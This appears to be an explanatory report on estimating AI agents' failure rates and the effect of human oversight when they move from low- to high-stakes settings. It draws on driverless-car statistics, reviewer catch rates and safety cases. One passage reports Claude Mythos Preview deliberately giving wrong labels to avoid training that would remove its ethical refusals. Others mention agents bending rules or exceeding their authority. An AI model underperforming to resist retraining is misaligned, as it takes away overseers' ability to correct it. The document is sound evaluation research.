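Even if the software firm's agent fails exactly as often in the hospital as it did in the office, it may do far more harm there. The expected harm over any period is

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *u* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of actions, *p* is the probability that an action fails, *u* is the share of failures that nobody catches in time, and *L* is the average loss from each uncaught failure. The value of *u* depends on oversight and is fixed at one half in the examples below.

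Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day in an office and fails in 0.1% of them. If half the failures go uncaught and each uncaught failure causes an average loss of $50, the expected harm is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $50, or $50 a day. In a hospital where the average loss is $5,000 and nothing else changes, the same agent's expected harm is $5,000 a day. A hospital that would accept no more than $50 a day therefore needs an agent that fails in at most one action in 100,000, which is 100 times less often.

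The $5,000 is also an estimate, and a record from a low-stakes setting may be a poor basis for it. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed usually do less damage, so the average harm per crash in that record would underestimate the harm per crash for the same cars on faster roads. An average estimated from a small number of failures can also miss rare, very large losses. If 99 failures in 100 cost $100 and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $10,100. A tester who saw 20 failures would have an 82% chance of seeing only $100 failures and estimating the average at $100.

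The failure rate itself may change because the agent or the people around it respond to the stakes. An agent told that a wrong order could kill a patient may ask more questions, or it may bend a rule to prevent an outcome it does not want. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, gave many more wrong labels when Lynch and colleagues told it that correct ones would train away ethical refusals. And someone who wants opioids has a stronger reason to deceive a prescribing agent than anyone has to deceive an agent that books meetings. To measure these changes, testers have to make the stakes in the test look as high as they will be in use.

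### The rule of three

The firm doesn't know that its agent's failure rate is 0.1%. It knows only that 1,000 office runs produced no harm. For *n* independent clean runs, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that solves the earlier equation, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so the limit is

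*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three, which Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising in 1983, gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs, at 95% confidence. That limit would still allow 3,000 failures in a million actions. A hospital that places 2,000 orders a day would reach a million in about 16 months.

The limit means that if the true failure rate were any higher than 0.3%, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would have no failures. It is not an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower or even zero. Nor does it mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, since that would depend on what else people know about the agent. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, two to 6.3/*n* and three to 7.8/*n*.

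Higher stakes require a larger test, because the tester has to show that the agent fails less often. Showing that an agent fails in less than 0.1% of actions takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing the hospital's rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Running that many tests may be feasible. EmbodiedGovBench completed 500 runs in six hours on one graphics processor, and at that speed 100 processors would finish 300,000 runs in a day and a half. Writing 300,000 different situations would be much harder, so testers are likely to run the same ones repeatedly.

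### Twenty scenarios, fifty times each

An agent that handles a scenario once will probably handle it again, so repeating a scenario adds less evidence than running a new one. Suppose the firm's 1,000 runs consist of 20 scenarios run 50 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3. A correlation of 0 means that two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 means that the agent either always or never fails in a given scenario.

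Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. They calculate how many independent interviews the sample is worth. For *n* runs with *m* runs of each scenario and a correlation of *ρ*, the formula is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) = 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 64

The 1,000 runs are therefore worth about 64 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4.7% instead of 0.3%. The table shows the result for other designs with the same correlation.

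| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 67 | 4.5% |

Running the same 20 scenarios 20 times as often hardly changes the limit, because however many times the firm repeats them, they can never provide more evidence than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent runs.

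The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only approximate for a record with no failures. The true limit depends on how failures are spread across scenarios. If the agent fails about a third of the time in a few kinds of scenario and never in the rest, the limit, calculated directly, is 4.6%. If failure rates vary more smoothly between scenarios (following a beta distribution, a common choice for rates), the limit is about 1.9%. Both limits are several times the 0.3% the firm would get by treating all 1,000 runs as independent.

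The firm also has to estimate the correlation, which it can't do from a clean record because every run had the same result. It could use a more common error, such as forgetting to ask for missing information, or data from an earlier version of the agent that did fail. Changing the names in an email doesn't make a new scenario if the agent faces the same difficulty. Even runs of different scenarios may succeed or fail together if they all use the same simulated mail software, and the formula ignores this.

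Repetition is still useful for studying a particular scenario. Fifty clean runs put an upper limit of about 6% on the agent's failure rate there, whereas one clean run barely limits it. A firm that cares about one dangerous situation, such as ordering a blood thinner for a patient who is already bleeding, has good reason to test that scenario many times.

### 275 million miles

Researchers who study driverless cars confronted this problem a decade ago. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If we treat each mile as an independent trial, the number of miles without a death is

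*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015, with people ready to take over.

This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 people killed in its crashes. The same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before companies put the cars on sale. Injuries are much more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

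Other estimates from that period also ran to billions of miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes 95% upper limits for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. The objection applies to RAND's estimates for fleets with crashes, but not to the 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for no failures.

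Driving that distance no longer looks impossible. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In March, Waymo (2026) put its pace at over 4 million miles a week, so the total should have passed 275 million in early July. The human death rate has barely changed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which would make the target about 272 million miles.

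But the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo. They killed a person in a pile-up in San Francisco, a motorcyclist in Arizona and, in August, a pedestrian in Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the human figure includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these. Two deaths in the 271.3 million miles to the end of June give an observed rate of 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.3. On this measure, the cars could therefore be much safer than human drivers or about half as safe. With three deaths, the fleet would need about 705 million miles before the limit fell to 1.10.

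The comparison is also rough because the national figure includes freeways and rural roads, and because of how people count crashes. Waymo notes that when two human drivers collide, their combined mileage includes one crash but two crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet's count includes every crash involving one of its cars, so a benchmark that counts each crash once is too strict for it. Waymo has enough miles for a statistically significant result on serious injuries and deaths combined, but says it still has too few for deaths alone.

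The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, but strictly, the formula requires all the miles to come from the same system. At 4 million miles a week, a single version would have to stay in use for 68 weeks to cover 272 million. Companies improve their software much more often than that, and each improvement makes the earlier miles less relevant to the version on the road.

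Waymo had to decide whether to run driverless cars long before it had such a record. According to Waymo (2020), its cars had driven themselves 20 million miles by September 2020, but only 74,000 of those miles were without a trained driver ready to take over. With no deaths in 74,000 miles, the upper limit on the death rate is about 4,050 per 100 million miles, roughly 3,700 times the human rate. The company relied on other evidence, including simulation.

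### Multiplying by a safety factor

Simulations tend to leave out things that cause failures. Testers may give agents fewer tools than they will have in use, feed them tidier information or watch them for too short a time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, suggests compensating with a safety factor. If an agent fails in 0.2% of simulated orders and the factor is 5, the hospital should plan for failures in 1% of real orders. The guide recommends a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex environment, but doesn't say how small or large.

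The idea comes from engineering. An engineer who expects a beam to carry 10 tonnes may design it to hold 20, to allow for weak steel, poor workmanship and unexpected loads. Engineers can justify the factor of 2 because they have loaded beams until they broke, measured how much the strength of steel varies and studied buildings that collapsed. Nobody has comparable records for a new agent in a new setting. The agent's failure rate may also rise much more abruptly than the strain on a beam does. One missing warning in the hospital's software could raise it from 0.2% to 20%.

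Multiplying the simulated failure rate also breaks down when that rate is very low or very high. If the simulation produced no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the factor, so the firm should multiply the upper limit instead. With a factor of 5, that gives 1.5% for 1,000 independent clean runs and more than 23% for the 20 repeated scenarios. A simulated failure rate of 20% and a factor of 10 would give an impossible 200%. Multiplying the odds avoids this, since odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, or a failure rate of about 71%.

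The most serious objection is that the factor is arbitrary unless someone has compared the simulation with the field, because nothing inside a simulation shows whether its factor should be 2 or 50. In one such comparison, OpenAI's forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 were too low by a factor of about 21 at worst. If the next kind of misbehaviour is similar to those 20, it has only about a one-in-21 chance of exceeding its forecast by a larger factor. A factor of 21 would therefore be defensible for similar chat models, but there is no reason to think it would suit an agent that orders medicines. It would also turn a limit of 0.3% into 6.3%, which is too high for many uses.

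The hospital could estimate its own factor from a small pilot. Suppose the agent fails in 0.2% of simulated orders and makes five mistakes in 500 real ones, with staff checking every order before it takes effect. The observed real failure rate is 1%, which gives a factor of 5, but with only five mistakes the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 12. The hospital should probably plan for a factor of 12 until it has more data. Reid and colleagues recommend moving in stages from simple simulations to realistic isolated tests, then to a limited pilot, then to full use with monitoring. Each move provides another comparison, but they warn that the closer supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear later.

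A guessed factor may still be better than none. Using the simulated rate unchanged amounts to choosing a factor of 1, which is also a guess and usually an optimistic one. If the firm writes down a factor of 5 and its reasons, a pharmacist who knows that the simulation left out emergency admissions can argue for 10. But a factor can't make up for a kind of task missing from the simulation, such as dosing.

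### Provoking failures

When a severe failure is too rare to appear in an ordinary test, testers can try to provoke it. Reid and colleagues consider attacks and deliberate disruptions better suited to finding rare failures than many runs under normal conditions. Kaur illustrates the gain in efficiency with invented numbers. If a method brings out harm in 90% of attempts on an unsafe system and 10% of attempts on a safe one, a single attempt without harm is nine times as likely with the safe system. If ordinary prompts bring out harm in 0.1% of attempts on the unsafe system and 0.05% on the safe one, a tester would need about 4,400 attempts, all without harm, for equally strong evidence.

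A method for bringing out harm is useful to the extent that it succeeds more often on unsafe systems than on safe ones. If it brings out harm in 90% of attempts on both, it can't tell them apart. Like any stress test, even a good method doesn't measure how often failures would happen in ordinary use.

No realistic amount of ordinary testing can tell us much about very rare harms. Kaur considers a system that has one of two possible harm rates, one half the other. Observing no harm in 100,000 independent trials would at least double the odds of the lower rate only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

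### Near misses and milder failures

Testers can also count milder events that sometimes turn into severe ones. The rate of severe failures is then the rate of mild events multiplied by the share that become severe. Suppose an agent proposes a questionable dose in 2% of orders, and one questionable dose in 500 seriously harms a patient. Serious harm would occur in 4 of every 100,000 orders. A test of 1,000 orders would have only a 4% chance of including a case of serious harm, but it would include about 20 questionable doses, enough for a rough estimate of the 2%. The one-in-500 figure would have to come from earlier experience.

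Waymo used near misses in this way when its cars still had trained drivers. If a driver took over, the company simulated what would have happened had the car continued by itself. Waymo could then classify a takeover in which nobody was hurt as a likely crash or an unnecessary intervention.

A near miss is most informative when only luck separates it from a severe failure. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that a routing error sent onto a freeway near San Francisco, where it was not qualified to drive. It stopped in the right-hand lane, and four vehicles drove around it safely. The fifth, an SUV, hit a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital. The first four drivers faced the same hazard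 as the fifth, so a record of the near misses would have revealed it before anyone crashed.

Mild failures are weaker evidence about severe ones when the two have different causes. Of the 186 crashes that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County by early October 2026, 82 happened while its car was stopped, according to the L.A. Times. Across Waymo's five cities, 41% of collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph. These crashes may show that the cars stop in awkward places, but they provide little information about whether a car traveling at 40 mph would brake in time for a child. Understanding AI reviewed 78 more serious crashes, which caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

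The share of mild events that become severe can also differ between systems. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have about one crash with serious injury or death for every 18 that injure anyone. Waymo had about 182 injury crashes. At the human ratio, about ten of these would have been serious, but about three were. For another system, the human ratio could underestimate the number of serious crashes. Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes because a safety measure could, for example, cause deaths but very few serious injuries, and counting only the injuries would make it look much safer than it was.

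Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. Kaur adopts medicine's condition that a substitute measure supports a claim about a severe outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. The hospital should therefore check whether serious harm is also more common among the patients, wards or versions of the agent with more questionable doses. If it has too few serious cases to check this, it can at least examine whether those cases began with the kind of mistake the firm is counting.

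Some dangerous mistakes have no milder form. An agent that estimates weights badly will make many small dosing errors and a few large ones, so the small errors are a useful warning. But an agent that confuses milligrams with micrograms makes a thousandfold error the first time. Training can also make small errors a less reliable warning of large ones. If the firm trains its agent to ask for missing weights, it may eliminate most of the questionable doses it was counting without fixing the confusion over units, so the count would fall much faster than the danger.

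Treating near misses as a warning takes less evidence than treating a low number of them as reassurance. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. A car that mishandles a construction zone at freeway speed is plainly dangerous, so regulators did not need to know what share of such incidents would kill someone. To conclude from a low number of incidents that deaths will be rare, they would need to know that share and trust that the incidents were recorded. According to the Tucson.com article *Data*, federal data showed no incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction when Waymo suspended freeway service there and in other cities in May.

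## Allowing for different human oversight

A supervised test measures the agent and its overseers together. The expected-harm calculation assumed that half of the agent's failures go uncaught, but the true share depends on the people around the agent and can change completely when the agent moves to a new workplace.

### Raw and residual failure rates

Let *r* be the raw failure rate, the share of actions that would fail if nobody intervened. Let *c* be the probability that someone notices a failure and stops it in time. The rate of failures that get through is

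residual failure rate = *r* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose an agent fails in 2% of its actions and a reviewer stops 90% of the failures, leaving a residual rate of 2% × 0.1, or 0.2%. A second workplace uses the same agent and an equally skilled reviewer, but this reviewer has time to check only one action in ten, picked at random. The reviewer stops 90% of the failures in that tenth, which is 9% of all failures, so the residual rate is 2% × 0.91, or 1.82%. Using the first workplace's rate to predict the second's would underestimate it by a factor of about nine.

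The residual rate also depends on how the reviewer chooses which actions to check. If the reviewer checks the riskiest tenth of actions, and that tenth contains half of the failures, *c* is 0.45 and the residual rate is 1.1%.

A test without overseers can produce the opposite error. An agent might fail in 2% of its actions in a simulation where nobody reviews its work. If hospital pharmacists would stop 90% of those failures, the simulation overstates the harm by a factor of ten. The hospital might then reject an agent that would have been safe enough with pharmacists checking its work.

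Testers can correct either error if they know both *r* and *c*, but a supervised test often reports only the residual rate. A residual rate of 0.2% could come from a raw rate of 1% with reviewers who stop 80% of failures, or from a raw rate of 4% with reviewers who stop 95%. In a workplace with no review, the second system would fail four times as often as the first.

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same reasoning to test cars with a person at the wheel. It treats the car and its supervisor as one system, whose failure rate includes the car's failure rate multiplied by the proportion of rescues that fail. That product leaves out failures that supervisors cause themselves, for example by swerving into the next lane when the car was about to stop safely.

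### With and without safety drivers in San Francisco

An early comparison of supervised and driverless cars shows how hard it can be to separate a system's record from that of its human overseers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco, excluding freeways, for human Uber drivers, test cars with safety drivers, and the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise.

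| Fleet | Period | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Crashes with a reported injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Uber drivers | 2020 | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 | 24.0% |
| Test cars with safety drivers | 2020–2022 | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 | 15.9% |
| Waymo, driverless, free rides | 2022–2023 | 0.99 | 14 | 14.1 | 0% |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 2022–2023 | 0.46 | 27 | 58.6 | 0% |
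| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 2022–2023 | 0.27 | 17 | 63.9 | 11.8% |

The supervised crash rate combines cars from four companies whose systems were at different stages of development, so comparing it with the driverless rates doesn't show that removing the safety driver made no difference at Waymo or quadrupled the crash rate at Cruise. To measure what safety drivers contribute, researchers would need crash rates for the same company's software with and without them.

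The supervised figure also doesn't show how often the cars would have crashed by themselves, because a crash that a safety driver prevents leaves no crash report. In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes, the automated system had disengaged just before the collision. Chen and Shladover count these because the system was driving until moments earlier. Safety drivers may have prevented many other crashes. An earlier study that Chen and Shladover cite concluded that 68% of disengagements happened when a collision was otherwise imminent. California required companies to report disengagements, but defined them too loosely for anyone to count the crashes that drivers prevented.

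Operators of driverless cars had to report every crash to NHTSA, however minor, whereas Uber drivers may not have told the company about all of theirs. Two university studies of leased ride-hail cars in the same city found 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles, although Chen and Shladover suspect that the estimate Cruise derived from these studies was too high. By those rates, Cruise's driverless cars crashed about 1.2 to 1.7 times as often as human drivers, instead of about four times.

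The driverless cars also ran more at night, when there was less traffic, while Uber's cars ran all day. Ride-hail drivers tend to be younger than other drivers and to work long hours, so they aren't typical of people driving in the city. Remote staff monitored the driverless cars, so the comparison is between human oversight in the car and human oversight from a distance.

Chen and Shladover considered the driverless samples too small to settle whether automated cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo's 14 crashes give a 95% interval of about 8 to 24 crashes per million miles, which includes the Uber rate. The interval for Cruise's two services combined is about 44 to 81, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two companies.

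The companies have since fared differently. Koopman (2024) recounts that California's motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its active fleet after a 2023 collision with a fire truck that caused an injury. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo has driven more than 270 times the driverless miles counted in this comparison, with the much lower injury rates described earlier.

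### A supervisor who had seen it work 73 times

Even a well-measured catch rate may not carry over to a new setting, because people tend to watch a system less closely when it seldom fails. The best-documented example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

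On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a set route at 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer avoid her. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision, and relied on the operator to step in.

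The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Her record was clean, and she had received a performance award a few months earlier. On the night of the crash, she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including for 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. Judged only by their outcomes, the 73 uneventful trips would have looked like evidence that the car and its operator were safe together. Those trips also gave her experience of a car that seemed to drive safely without her help.

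The operator's phone use was misconduct, since Uber banned it at the wheel, but NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to set in when people supervise a reliable machine. It cites research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and an earlier finding that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Other operators broke the rule too. Uber seldom reviewed the videos from its in-car cameras, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had used their phones.

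Uber had also reduced its oversight about five months before the crash by removing the second operator, who had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. The remaining operator took over that task and lost a colleague who might have noticed the pedestrian or the phone. Miles driven with two operators were therefore weak evidence about the safety of the same car with one. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed cameras that send an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

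People supervising a system pay less attention as it becomes more reliable, so improving the system can make the combination of system and supervisor less safe. Suppose a test car's driver has to intervene every 100 miles and, while alert, fails to do so one time in 1,000. That leaves one uncorrected failure per 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the car until the driver has to intervene only every 1,000 miles, but the driver, who now has little to do, fails to do so one time in 50. Uncorrected failures double, to one per 50,000 miles. If the car improves until the driver has to intervene only every 100,000 miles, even a driver who fails to do so half the time leaves one uncorrected failure per 200,000 miles.

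These numbers are invented, and nobody knows where the dangerous middle range lies for a particular system. But they show why the software firm can't combine a new, more reliable agent's raw failure rate with the catch rate it measured when reviewers were correcting the old agent several times a day.

### Less time to step in

A reviewer has to notice a failure before the harm becomes permanent, and the time available depends on the work. Suppose a reviewer notices half of an agent's errors within a minute and 90% within an hour. If an office pays its invoices in one batch each evening, the reviewer can stop at least 90% of the bad payments entered at least an hour before the batch. If a hospital's dispensing machine releases a medicine one minute after the order, the same reviewer can stop only 50% of the bad orders. If the agent makes errors in 2% of cases, the rate of errors that get past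 the reviewer is at most 0.2% for those payments and 1% for the hospital orders, even though the agent and the reviewer are equally good in both settings.

High order volume further reduces the time available for each check. A pharmacist who spends 30 seconds on each of 2,000 daily orders needs almost 17 hours. To finish in an eight-hour shift, the pharmacist would have to check each order in about 14 seconds or leave more than half of them unread. Neither problem would appear in a pilot study with 50 orders a day.

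Agents can also act too fast for a person to follow. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites, some of which had manipulative designs. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Slowing the agent down in a test would give its overseers an advantage they might not have at work.

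A reviewer who sees an action only afterwards can still help if someone can undo it. A spot check that finds a misfiled document leads to a correction, but one that finds a confidential file in a stranger's inbox comes too late. The firm should therefore estimate *c* separately for reversible and irreversible actions, since a high catch rate for reversible actions is weak evidence about the rate for irreversible ones.

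### How closely people watch software agents

Most field data about supervising AI agents comes from programming, because people still rarely use agents for other work (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). The traditional default in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is to ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file.

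Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review. If 2% of the proposed actions were bad, a reviewer who approved 98% might have caught every bad one or rejected 2% at random. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they seem to engage more when they judge a whole approach, although some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than errors.

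Evaluators have to plant failures to find out whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers caught 13.6% of failures, they would reduce a raw failure rate of 2% only to about 1.7%.

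Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The decline during sessions is consistent with what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, though testers who reached 50 requests may have differed in other ways from those who saw the command early.

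Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its agents, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. The study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that part of the change may be users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate shows how many failures the users missed.

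Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners scrutinized an agent varied with their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. The hospital's staff might therefore check a medicine order more carefully than a programmer checks a routine command. But time pressure reduces scrutiny, and hospitals have plenty of it. The paper also describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority.

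Reviewers also miss some kinds of failure much more often than others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had an error that made the checks fail, and sometimes had an error that passed them. Participants readily noticed the errors that failed the checks, but they often missed the ones that passed while feeling highly confident, so asking reviewers how carefully they checked is a poor way to estimate *c*. Some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) treat passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct, so errors that pass the checks would be especially dangerous among them.

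An average catch rate can therefore change even if the reviewers don't. Suppose an agent's 2% raw failure rate consists of 1.5% visible failures and 0.5% silent ones, and reviewers stop all of the visible failures and 60% of the silent ones. They stop 90% of failures overall, which leaves a failure rate of 0.2%. If the hospital's work produces 1% visible failures and 1% silent ones, the same reviewers stop 80%, which leaves 0.4%. A second reviewer would help much less than the formula implies. If each of two reviewers independently stopped 90% of failures, only 1% of failures would get past both, but two people who rely on the same passed checks will tend to miss the same errors.

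Testbeds for agents rarely reproduce any of this. In ODCV-Bench the agent works alone, so *c* is zero and the score is a raw rate. In the joint evaluation by Singapore and Korea, a language model played the user and, unlike a person, doesn't get tired after 50 requests. A person who can refuse every action won't necessarily refuse every bad one, though a company may cite its approval step as if *c* were one. The results with planted commands suggest that *c* is much closer to zero than to one for programmers who approve one command after another. No comparable measurement exists for agents in hospitals, and a physician who reviews a few prescriptions may do far better.

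### What to record in a test

To let others allow for different oversight, the tester should keep four things separate in the logs:

| Record | What to write down | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw failures | Every action that would have failed, including those that someone stopped | Gives *r*, the rate without oversight |
| Interventions | Who stepped in, what prompted them, and whether it was necessary | Gives *c*, and the cost of false alarms |
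| Timing | When the failure became visible, when someone noticed it and stopped it, and when it would have been too late | Shows whether reviewers could keep up with faster work |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo the harm, how long that would take and what it would cost | Shows which failures a later check could still repair |

The tester should also note how many reviewers there were, what share of actions they checked and what else they had to do at the time. A log that recorded only "human supervised" would not show Uber's change from two operators to one.

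When a person stops a failure partway through, the tester has to judge what would have happened otherwise. Waymo, for example, has simulated what its cars would have done without a takeover. In an office test, the tester can copy the simulated company at the moment of the intervention and let the agent continue in the copy. The tester should also record unnecessary interventions, because they can make an agent look safe by preventing it from doing its work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people supervising web agents often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected.

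A simple scale may be enough for reversibility. Anthropic graded harm in real programming sessions from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action within the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 includes deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. The hospital would need its own version, since a delayed blood test and a fatal dose have no equivalents in programming.

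The firm can measure the raw error rate, *r*, in its own simulation, but *c*, the share of errors caught, has to be measured with the people who will do the reviewing, at their normal workload. The hospital could plant harmless errors among invented orders and count how many its pharmacists stop. If they stop 45 of 50, the 95% interval for *c* is about 78% to 97%, and a raw error rate of 2% would leave a residual error rate of between 0.07% and 0.44%.

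Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because pharmacists who find an error every hour will stay alert for the next. If real errors occur once in 1,000 orders and the hospital handles 2,000 orders a day, planting 50 errors would take 25 days. Planting an error in every tenth order would be faster, but it would measure the attention of pharmacists who expect the agent to fail.

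## Writing the safety argument and checking it after deployment

A safety case is a written argument that shows how test results, such as a reweighted failure rate and an estimate of how many failures reviewers would catch, support a claim. Its author breaks the claim into smaller statements that would together make it true, then supports each one with evidence or an openly stated assumption. If the tests took place in one setting and the claim concerns another, at least one statement must give a reason why the results should carry over.

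### From shop refunds to insurance claims

Suppose a company has built an agent that decides refund requests for an online shop, and wants to sell it to a travel insurer. The company tested the agent on 4,000 different requests in a simulated shop. In 3,000 of them, the agent had enough information to apply the shop's rules, and it decided 15 wrongly (0.5%). In the other 1,000, information was missing or contradictory, and the agent decided 40 wrongly (4%).

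The insurer would start with claims of less than $500 for lost or damaged luggage. Its staff checked 500 past claims of this kind and found that 60% were incomplete or contradictory. Reweighting the shop results to match this mix gives a predicted error rate of 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 4%, or 2.6%. To leave some margin, the insurer says only that the agent will wrongly decide no more than 5% of luggage claims under $500, before any check by staff. A short safety case for this could have seven steps.

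| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the simulated shop, the agent wrongly decided 0.5% of complete requests and 4% of incomplete ones | Data: 4,000 graded requests |
| 2 | The graders recognised wrong decisions | Mostly data: two people graded a sample separately and rarely disagreed |
| 3 | About 60% of luggage claims will be incomplete | Data on past claims, and a judgement that future ones will be similar |
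| 4 | The agent will make errors on incomplete claims as often as on incomplete refund requests, and likewise for complete ones | Judgement |
| 5 | Luggage claims involve no kind of decision that the shop test lacked | Judgement of two claims handlers who read 100 past claims |
| 6 | The insurer will run the same model and scaffold, and change only the written rules | Data: a record of software versions |
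| 7 | An error rate of 5% is acceptable | Judgement of the insurer, which can correct small payments later |

Every number in the prediction comes from steps 1 and 3, but no data supports step 4, which applies the shop's numbers to the insurer. The 2.6% has a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 3.4%, based on chance variation in the company's samples, and this interval applies only if step 4 is true.

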